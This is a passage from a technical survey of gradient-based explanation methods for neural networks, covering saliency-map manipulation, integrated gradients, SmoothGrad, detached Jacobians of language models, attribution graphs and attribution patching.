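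Wilming and colleagues treat this as an error because they require an important feature to be statistically related to the class. But explaining a model differs from explaining the data, and the classifier x1 − x2 uses x2. Changing x2 alone changes the output, removing it makes the predictions worse, and an attacker who wants the smallest change that flips the class should alter both features equally. The weights (1, −1) therefore correctly describe the model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes the same distinction, listing the features related to the target (here only x1) separately from those that influence the model (here both).

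For questions about the data, Haufe and colleagues suggest replacing each weight with the covariance between its feature and the model's output. They call the result an activation pattern, which is unrelated to the on/off patterns of ReLU units. In the first example, the output is s, so the covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 if the disturbance is independent of the signal. Brain-imaging researchers still use this transformation, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

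The covariances cannot replace the gradient as a description of the model, because they change with the data. If the same classifier, x1 − x2, receives data in which x1 = s and x2 = −s, its output is 2s and the covariances are 2 and −2. The input x2 now counts as informative, although the model and its gradient have not changed. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon who must decide which brain tissue to remove with an engineer who builds a device to read a paralysed patient's intentions. The surgeon needs to know where the signal comes from, and the classifier's weights could point to the wrong tissue. The engineer needs the weight on x2 to get an accurate output.

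## Noisy, manipulated and averaged gradients

A ReLU network's output is continuous, but its gradient can jump at every fold because the affine functions that meet there can have different slopes. In the two-input example, moving from (0.5, −0.01) to (0.5, 0.01) changes g only from 1.5 to 1.49, while the gradient changes from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1). Two almost identical images with almost identical scores can therefore have very different saliency maps, and an attacker can use this to give an image nearly any map they choose. The usual remedy is to average gradients over many inputs. The average is steadier, but it is no longer the network's gradient at the image, so it needs a separate interpretation.

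### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient of an untrained ReLU network varies with its input. They built networks with a single input, a single output and 200 units per hidden layer, and calculated the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, because each unit that switches on adds one small random weight. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated, even though the inputs were only about 0.016 apart.

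They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends on how many active paths they share. If each input turns on half the units in every layer, and half of those are also on for the other input, each layer halves the share of common paths. L layers then reduce the correlation to 1/2^L, about 0.001 for ten layers.

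Two unrelated inputs typically overlap that much in a network with batch normalisation, but two nearly identical images share far more active units. By the same calculation, the correlation after 50 layers is about 0.6 if 99% of the active units stay on in every layer, and about 0.005 if only 90% do. In a very deep network, a small change to an image therefore leaves the gradient intact only if it switches very few units per layer.

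Skip connections greatly slow the loss of correlation between gradients as networks get deeper. For a residual network with batch normalisation and L layers, Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. At 100 layers, they predict a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales each block's output by 0.1 before adding it. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the gradients for different images had a visible structure in a 50-layer residual network but not in a 50-layer plain one.

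These results describe networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training, but Samek and colleagues show that it can persist. They fed consecutive frames of a weightlifting video to a trained VGG-16, which has no skip connections, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score. We can't tell from one video clip how common this is.

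The saliency maps of two similar images may therefore differ only because some units switched. Each map is the exact gradient at its own image, so these differences are not measurement errors, although people often call them noise. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is uncertain whether the fluctuations encode real features of the model or result from the limitations of the explanation method.

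### Choosing an image's explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far an attacker can push this. They start from an image x and a target map h_t, and look for a slightly changed image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h_t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

Here h(x′) is the explanation for the changed image and f is the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the output the same, and γ sets the balance between them. They minimise the sum by gradient descent, moving pixel values back into the valid range after each step.

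This fails if the network uses ReLUs and the explanation is its gradient. To improve the first term, gradient descent needs to know how the gradient changes with the input, but within a linear region it does not change at all. At (0.5, −0.1) in the two-input example, the gradient is (−1, 0) and stays (−1, 0) for any small enough change, so the search gets no hint that raising x2 by slightly more than 0.1 would alter it. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU during the search with

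softplus_β(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β.

The slope of softplus, 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), rises gradually from 0 to 1. The gap between softplus and ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it is ln 2/β, or about 0.07 for β = 10 and 0.007 for β = 100. They usually increased β from 10 to 100 during the search, and they tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

Their main experiment used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and 100 images for each of six explanation methods. Three of the methods were the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, and the other three use modified rules to pass relevance or gradients back through the layers. In each run, they picked two random images and altered one to make its explanation match the other's, so that, for example, the map for a dog showed the outline of a cat. For all six methods, the new explanations closely resembled their targets and the altered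 images looked almost unchanged. The predicted class never changed, and the vector of class probabilities typically moved by only about 0.001. The attack also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. In one case, the target map was a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

Lerma and Lucas moved a Grad-CAM map by altering the model, whereas this attack alters only the input. The attacker needs the network's weights to run the search. When the explanation is the plain gradient, the manipulated map is still the correct gradient at the manipulated image, so it correctly predicts the effect of very small changes to that image. It would be a mistake to read the map as the reason for the prediction, as a doctor checking a diagnosis might.

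### How curvature limits the change

Because the attack keeps the output nearly constant, the image moves along a surface of constant output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the gradient of the score difference is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so its direction can change only as fast as the surface bends. For networks with softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

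‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q).

Here p and q are two nearby points on the surface, n is the gradient scaled to length 1, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between them. λ_max is the largest principal curvature in the area, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. For example, a circle of radius 2 has curvature 0.5, so moving 0.2 along it changes n by at most 0.1.

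The bound allows a large change if the surface is sharply curved, or if it winds so much that two points a short straight-line distance apart are far apart along the surface.

Replacing ReLU with softplus in the two-input example turns the fold at (2, 0) into a rounded bend. For large β, the curvature where the bend crosses x2 = 0 is about 0.18β, or 1.8 for β = 10 and 18 for β = 100. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit, so the bound provides no guarantee for the ReLU network.

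The defence follows from the factor β. Dombrowski and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged but calculate its explanations on a copy with softplus units. They call this β-smoothing, and it takes one forward and one backward pass. A β of around 1 works well. As they lowered β, the original explanations of manipulated images reappeared for every explanation method they considered.

An attacker who knows about the defence can target the smoothed explanation directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this, the results matched their targets less closely than before. However, for five of the six methods, they ran the search on the smoothed version for 200 or 500 steps, compared with 500 or 1,500 on the original, and used smaller steps. A smoother objective may need fewer steps, but some of the apparent robustness could come from the weaker search. The theorem does not rule this out, because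 lowering an upper limit on the change does not prove that the change itself becomes smaller.

### Integrated gradients as a sum over regions

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference point, called the baseline, to the input, then multiplies the average for each feature by the change in that feature. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so this calculation reduces to a finite sum. For each region the line crosses, we multiply the region's gradient by the change in each feature inside it, then add the results.

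In the two-input example, the path from (−0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5) crosses one fold, where x1 = 0:

| Part of the path | Change in (x1, x2) | Gradient | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.25) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.25) |
| (0, 0.75) to (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.75) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −0.75) |
| Whole path | (2, 1) | | (−1.5, −1) |

The attributions sum to −2.5, which equals the change in g, from 1.5 to −1. Using only the gradient at the end of the path would give −2 and −1, which sum to −3. Integrated gradients weights each region's gradient by the length of the path inside that region, so a narrow region with an unusual gradient has little effect. This makes the method less sensitive to shattering than a single gradient.

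Most users approximate the average with gradients at evenly spaced points, normally the start of each interval. This gives x1 an attribution of −1 with two samples and −1.4 with ten, instead of −1.5. The standard advice is to use enough samples for the attributions to add up to roughly the change in the output.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this advice on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their ExactLine algorithm finds every kink on the path, so they could compare the approximation with the exact result, using a black baseline. The table shows the average errors and the average number of gradients needed to come reliably within 5% of the exact result. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples.

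| Network | Error with the standard advice | Gradients for the exact result | Samples at the start of each interval | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The standard check can pass before the attributions are accurate because it tests only their total, and errors in the 3,072 separate features can cancel. More samples don't always help, as Sotoudeh and Thakur found cases where five samples gave a very accurate result but four or six gave a very poor one. They recommend the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at both ends of each interval, although it was less accurate for some images. In the two-input example, the rule happens to be exact with two intervals, but with three it gives x1 an attribution of −1.67.

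### Baselines and paths

Exact computation removes the sampling error, but the result still depends on the baseline. For the same input, (1.5, 1.5), the baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of −1.5 and −1.5, and the boundary point (1, 1) gives −0.5 and −0.5. Both baselines give the two features equal attributions, but the baseline (−0.5, 0.5) does not. None of these answers is wrong, because each explains the change from a different starting point.

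With a black baseline, a black pixel always receives an attribution of zero because it does not differ from the baseline, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological". They also point out that the first part of the path runs through inputs unlike the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18. Its score, DiffID, depends on how the prediction changes when pixels are inserted or deleted in order of importance. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image, so changing the baseline alone almost doubled the score. The paper's own method, which takes a different path from the baseline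 to the image, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345.

Averaging over many baselines reduces dependence on any single one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which draws baselines from a reference distribution, usually the data. Boundary-based integrated gradients instead uses an adversarial example as its baseline.

The path also matters whenever features interact. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), and the straight path attributes 0.5 to each feature. Raising x1 first and then x2 changes the output only during the second step, so x2 gets all of the attribution. The opposite order gives all of it to x1. In the earlier two-input example, every path gives the same attributions because g is a sum of separate functions of x1 and x2. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several methods that alter the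 path, including one that blurs the image progressively and one that picks points where the gradient is small.

### Gradients of a blurred model

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. Averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the outputs and then taking the gradient:

average of ∇f(x + ε) = ∇(average of f(x + ε))

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a blurred model, whose score at each input is the network's average score over noisy copies of that input. As Sarpong and Commey note, this holds only if the gradients are averaged with their signs. On a fine zigzag with slopes of +1 and −1, the signed average is about 0, which matches the flat overall trend, but the average of the absolute values is 1.

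In the two-input example, each entry of the averaged gradient is minus the share of noisy copies for which that unit is on. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, this gives:

| Input | Gradient | Averaged gradient | Gradient at the nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | (−1, −1) | (−0.84, −0.58) | (−1, −1) |
| (0.5, −0.1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.84, −0.42) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.02, −0.02) | (−1, −1) |

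At (0.5, −0.1), averaging restores x2, which the plain gradient omits, and reduces the angle to the boundary normal from 45 degrees to 18. At (−1, −1), it gives a very small vector in exactly the right direction. But at (0.5, 0.1), the plain gradient is already correct, and averaging turns it 10 degrees away from the normal.

Replacing ReLU with softplus has nearly the same effect as averaging gradients over noisy inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two give the same gradient for a single ReLU unit if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. By their formula, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to a β of about 3.5, which gives a gradient of (−0.85, −0.41) at (0.5, −0.1). The proof does not extend to deeper networks, but they found that the two methods produce similar-looking maps for them. SmoothGrad is slower because it typically needs 10 to 50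 noisy copies of the input.

LIME's weights approach SmoothGrad's averaged gradient as the number of altered copies of the input grows, provided that LIME makes those copies by adding normally distributed noise and fits its linear model by ordinary least squares with a constant term. The two methods differ when LIME uses coarser features, such as whole patches of an image.

SmoothGrad's noise moves an image much further than the amount added to each pixel suggests. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the image a straight-line distance of about 39, roughly a fifth of the length of a typical image vector. That is about 100 times the distance to the nearest boundary that DeepFool found for GoogLeNet, although the noise moves the image in random directions, along which the network's output usually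 changes much less. SmoothGrad may describe the broad trend around an image well and still give little information about that boundary.

### Whether smoothing explains the same model

One objection to all these methods is that they explain a different model from the one that made the prediction. For an input of 0, softplus with a β of 1 outputs 0.69 while ReLU outputs 0, and these differences can build up over many layers. The softplus copy might not predict the same class as the original.

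Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define an explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original and smoothed models, summed over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. At (0.5, −0.1) in the two-input example, the plain gradient is (−1, 0) and SmoothGrad gives (−0.84, −0.42), so the squared distance is about 0.20. Yet the SmoothGrad vector is closer in direction to the boundary normal. The gap therefore measures faithfulness to the gradient at the input, not to the nearby decision boundary.

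Many explanation methods smooth the model only implicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the gap indirectly. They break each map into spatial frequencies, from broad patches to pixel-level grain, and calculate the average frequency. They then estimate the gap as the difference between the explanation's average and the plain gradient's.

They also trained new networks with softplus units instead of smoothing existing ones. The table compares an ordinary ReLU network to a softplus network with β = 0.9. Both were plain convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it is passed back through the layers.

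| Explanation | Frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Frequency, softplus | Gap, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Training with softplus almost halved the average frequency of the plain gradient, bringing it well below what SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network. On all four datasets, the frequency rose on average as β increased and the units became more like ReLUs. Because ReLU networks usually learn faster, Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the comparison fair by stopping training at a set validation accuracy for each dataset.

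This answers the objection for anyone who can choose the network, because the smoother map is the exact gradient of the model in use. It doesn't help explain an existing ReLU network. A smooth map may also not match the normal to the decision boundary.

The estimated gap is a weak measure of faithfulness because it shows how much a method smooths a map, which is only part of how much the method distorts it. Integrated gradients averages over a whole path and multiplies the result by the change in each feature, which can alter a map completely. Its gap on the ReLU network is still only 0.007, because its map is about as grainy as the gradient. The measure also ignores shifts and rotations, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, so moving all the highlighted pixels from a dog to the sofa beside it could leave the gap at zero.

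They also found that a network's depth had little effect on how grainy its maps were. This does not contradict the results on shattering, because a map can be smooth and still change completely from one image to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the gradients of different inputs in untrained networks, whereas graininess is measured within a single map from a trained network.

Adversarial training also changes the model instead of the explanation. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), adversarial training produces sparser maps that are more stable under random noise, but the maps can still be brittle. The paper therefore adds a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps during training.

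### The case for altering the gradient

By contrast, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that the exact gradient leaves out patterns that the network uses. A pattern such as a dog's face may involve many units, some just below their thresholds. A ReLU that is off removes its part of the pattern from the gradient, even if a tiny change in its input would turn it on.

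Their method leaves the forward pass unchanged but softens the ReLUs in the backward pass. At each ReLU, it multiplies the gradient by Φ(z/τ) instead of 1 or 0. Here z is the unit's input, τ is usually 0.6, and Φ(z/τ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z/τ. The method treats max-pooling similarly, giving some weight to values just below the maximum. Computing the result, which they call a soft pullback, takes about one backward pass.

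At (0.5, −0.1) in the two-input example, the soft pullback is (−0.80, −0.43). Moving against it reaches the boundary after a distance of 1.18, compared with 1.5 for the true gradient and 1.13 for the shortest route. From (0.5, −0.7), the second unit is too far from its threshold to turn on along the way, and the distance is 1.52 for the soft pullback and 1.5 for the true gradient. Softening therefore helps only if the units it restores would turn on within the distance being considered.

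In a network with one hidden layer, softening the gates is the same as averaging the gradient over suitable noise. In deeper networks, multiplying the softened gates layer by layer gives the average only if the gates vary independently. Satkiewicz and colleagues consider this independence less plausible for attention and normalisation layers. Without it, the soft pullback may not be the gradient of any model, even a blurred one.

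Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, a VGG network and a vision transformer. They replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation procedures and compared the results on five measures. Pullbacks improved the result in 46 of the 60 comparisons, worsened it in 7 and made no clear difference in 7. On the two ReLU networks, they improved 33 of 40 comparisons. On the transformer, where the pullbacks also hold the attention weights fixed, they improved only 13 of 20 and worsened 5.

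For the ResNet-50, replacing the plain gradient with the soft pullback had these effects:

| Measure | Gradient | Soft pullback |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity: error in predicting how the score responds to changes in the image (lower is better) | 83.3 | 6.0 |
| Maximum sensitivity: how much the explanation changes when the image changes slightly (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Focus: how well the explanation concentrates on the right parts of a mosaic of images (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.75 |

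The infidelity result is the most relevant to whether the network uses the restored patterns. No explanation can score better than the true gradient for small enough changes, so the soft pullback's advantage must come from larger changes, which make units switch. The sensitivity result is weaker evidence, because an explanation that was the same for every image would get a perfect score.

Their most striking examples come from following the soft pullback for several steps, recalculating it each time. Steps towards the class "ostrich" added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches, while the same procedure with gradients mostly produced noise. This shows that the network's weights contain recognisable ostrich features, but not that those features decided its prediction for the original photograph. These stepwise explanations also tended to depend less on the chosen class. On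 the ResNet-50, the average similarity between explanations for different classes was 0.21, against 0.002 for gradients. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect visual features that classes share.

They tested only image classifiers and used the same softening for every layer of a given type. They also acknowledge that no test of an explanation's quality is generally accepted. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* also warns that explanations with a modified backward pass need careful interpretation.

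Independent support for their position comes from Guo and colleagues' linear backpropagation. A single step along its altered gradient fooled the unmodified VGG-19 more often than a step along the true gradient did, so the altered gradient must have contained information about the network's behaviour one step away that the true gradient lacked.

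## Linear explanations of language models

A transformer with smooth components has no linear regions, so no affine function describes it exactly over even a small neighbourhood of a prompt. But at a single prompt, we can write its output as a linear sum over the prompt's embeddings that is exact apart from rounding. Several explanation methods rely on such sums. The coefficients in these sums look like gradients but generally aren't, which limits what researchers can predict from them. Attribution patching, a common way to find which parts of a model matter for an answer, uses the true gradient, and researchers can test its predictions by changing those parts.

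### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from the fact that each operation in many transformers has the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. Running the model on a prompt gives every A(x) a definite value. Golden holds these values constant and differentiates what remains, which affects three kinds of component:

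- RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square. Golden treats the divisor as a constant.
- Swish multiplies z by 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Golden treats the second factor as a constant, and does the same with the gate of a gated unit.
- Attention outputs a weighted sum of values. Golden treats the weights as constants, so the output is linear in the values.

The forward pass does not change. The matrix of derivatives computed this way is the detached Jacobian, with one block J_i for each input token, and the model's final vector is

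y = J_1 x_1 + J_2 x_2 + … + J_k x_k,

where x_i is the embedding of token i. There is no constant term because the method assumes linear layers without biases, which many open-weight models have. In Llama 3.2 3B an embedding has 3,072 entries, so each J_i has about 9.4 million.

Golden tested Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and versions of DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. In double precision, the sum reproduced the final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The algebra guarantees this match, so the test mainly checks the code and the rounding.

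Multiplying the same embeddings by the ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the output. This mismatch arises in RMSNorm, for example, because it rescales every vector to the same length. Scaling the input up or down therefore doesn't change the output, so the ordinary Jacobian times an input such as (3, 4) is (0, 0). With the divisor frozen at 3.54, the Jacobian divides each entry by 3.54 and gives (0.85, 1.13), which is RMSNorm's actual output. In a ReLU network without biases, the two Jacobians are equal, which is why earlier work on such networks could use the ordinary one.

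### Why this does not make a model locally linear

An earlier version of Golden's paper described language models as "locally linear". The published version calls them "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate because, according to Golden, the match holds only at the input and the detached Jacobian is very different at nearby inputs.

For a single Swish unit at z = 2, the frozen factor is 0.881 and the ordinary derivative is 1.091. Multiplying z by the frozen factor gives the correct output, 1.76. The table compares the two slopes' predictions for three changes to z.

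| Change in z | True change in output | Frozen slope | Ordinary derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 2.1 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.109 |
| From 2 to 1 | −1.03 | −0.88 | −1.09 |
| From 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −1.76 | −2.18 |

The frozen slope underestimates the effect of the small step by about a fifth. It gives the exact effect of removing the whole input, because Swish is zero at zero and the frozen slope is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point. The method is not exact for a whole network, because removing one token also changes the attention weights and gates that the method holds constant.

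The frozen coefficients also do not locate the decision boundary. If the score difference is Swish(z) − 1, the classes tie at z = 1.28, a distance of 0.72 from z = 2. Linear extrapolation from z = 2 gives a distance of 0.86 with the frozen slope and 0.70 with the ordinary derivative. The ordinary derivative is more accurate here only because Swish is nearly straight over that distance.

There is also more than one way to freeze. Consider a gated unit that outputs x1·Swish(x2), at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2:

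| Coefficients | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate frozen | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| x1 and the factor inside Swish frozen | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Ordinary derivative | 1.76 | 2.18 | 3.94 |

The first two rows both reproduce the output exactly but attribute it to entirely different features. Freezing the gate, as Golden does, gives x2 zero attribution, although raising x2 to 2.1 would raise the output by 0.109. Any feature that acts only through gates, attention weights or normalisation is likewise missing from the sum.

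Golden considers the lack of local validity less serious for language models, because their real inputs are token embeddings and there is no obvious need to know what happens between them. But replacing a word moves the input much further than a small step does, and predicting the effect requires the values for the new prompt rather than the frozen values from the old one.

### Low rank

Golden also studied the matrices using the singular value decomposition. It breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix stretches that input direction. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, estimates how many directions matter. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of (100 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.02.

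Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.01 for Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 for Llama 3.2 3B. Many of the leading directions corresponded to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the output directions included "most" and "first", and the input directions included "bridge" and "Marin".

Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The measurements support this only for individual prompts, since each prompt has its own matrices and their leading directions can differ. A dominant direction may also matter little for the choice between two tokens. At a stable rank of 1.01, the second singular value can still be a tenth as large as the first. If the first direction raises both tokens' logits equally, the second determines which logit is higher.

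Golden also computed the matrices for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied them to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". In response to a prompt about a trip to New York, Gemma 3 12B made up a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". These pilot examples suggest that the matrices contain the concept, but they don't test whether the coefficients correctly explain the original prediction, because a matrix with one dominant output direction pushes almost any input towards the same words.

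### Relevance propagation

Researchers were already freezing parts of transformers to explain them before Golden's paper. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, passes a model's output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs, keeping the total the same. LRP passes a unit's share back unchanged at an activation function, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). For Swish at z = 2, the input of 2 therefore receives 1.76. This is equivalent to multiplying the input by 0.881, which is also Golden's frozen slope.

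Transformers need extra rules for attention and normalisation. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that gradient × input fails to preserve the total contribution through either operation, and that the failure is particularly severe in LayerNorm. This fits the RMSNorm calculation above, in which the contributions sum to zero whatever the output is. To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants when computing the explanation. This is usually faster than gradient × input, and never slower, because the backward pass has fewer terms.

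Early versions for transformers applied these rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions of the feed-forward blocks. Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes its efficient form as gradient × input with modified derivatives at activation functions, attention and normalisation. Computing this form takes only one backward pass.

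Proponents value these methods because the contributions add up to the output. This requirement is weak, since both ways of freezing the gated unit meet it. A rule for dividing credit between two multiplied factors is a convention, so we need another test, such as an intervention, to choose one.

### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs apply the same step to the internal features of a language model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, the researchers then freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors, so the result reproduces the model's activations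 and logits exactly.

With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a linear sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and correction terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the linear paths from s to t. The graph consists of these contributions. Removing the weaker parts typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold, at the cost of 20% of the behaviour explained.

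Ameisen and colleagues liken this model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near a point and diverges from it farther away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the derivative, whereas the frozen model is guaranteed to match only the value. They acknowledge that the frozen model may not use the same mechanisms as the original, and they test this by altering features in the original model. The effects were generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. Without the correction terms and the freezing, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, so the frozen model's match to the original can depend heavily on the corrections.

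Explanations that freeze attention don't show why the model attended to particular tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph contained a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. The model had evidently copied the name, but the graph didn't explain how it found the right word to copy. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question linked the letter B in the question to the answer B without explaining why the model chose B over A or C.

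Kamath and colleagues base their remedy on the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of a query and a key. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. Suppose the query contains features with activations 2 and 1, and the key contains features with activations 3 and 1. If the two first features interact with strength 0.5, the two second features interact with strength 1, and no other pairs interact, the score is 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 4. The first pair contributes three quarters of it. The researchers also calculate how much each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, contributes to each link in the graph.

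For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads responded to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice case, the heads responded to a feature marking the correct answer.

This explains the scores but not the attention weights, which depend on how the scores compare. In the numerical example, a score of 4 gives a weight of 0.98 if the only other position scores 0, but 0.27 if it scores 5. Explaining why a head attended to one word may therefore require explaining why it ignored another, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects. The new graphs are also less linear. To track individual heads, they use features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the model's activations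 at each layer as a combination of a few active features. Contributions through the feed-forward blocks are then gradients of a nonlinear function, which may be accurate only very close to the prompt.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures the effect of a component directly. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as one about Barcelona and one about Beijing, copy one internal activation from the second run into the first, and record how much the output changes. Each measurement needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

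Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If δ is the change in an activation and M is the output of interest, the estimate is

∇M · δ,

where the gradient is taken with respect to that activation. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Unlike the detached Jacobian, it uses the true derivative, so it is correct for small enough changes. But swapping in an activation from another prompt is often a large change, and the estimate is then only as good as the model is linear over that distance.

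Saturated attention is one case where attribution patching fails. When only one key changes, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of its score, almost flat at both ends. Suppose the key's score is 8 above that of its only competitor, which gives it a weight of 0.9997, and patching lowers the score to 2 below. The weight falls by 0.88. The slope at the starting point is only 0.000335, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.0034, less than a two-hundredth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. The recalculation for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

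A different failure occurs when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the effects are 1.00 and −0.95, the total is 0.05. A 5% error that changes the second to −0.9975 reduces the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. For three neurons whose underestimated effects this corrected, the ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two are consistent with cancellation, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel.

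In their experiments on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried, and the two corrections improved it further. They used it only to decide which components to measure first. Overestimating a component therefore does little harm, because measuring it corrects the error, but an underestimated component may never be measured.

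### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. By Taylor's theorem, the true effect is

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

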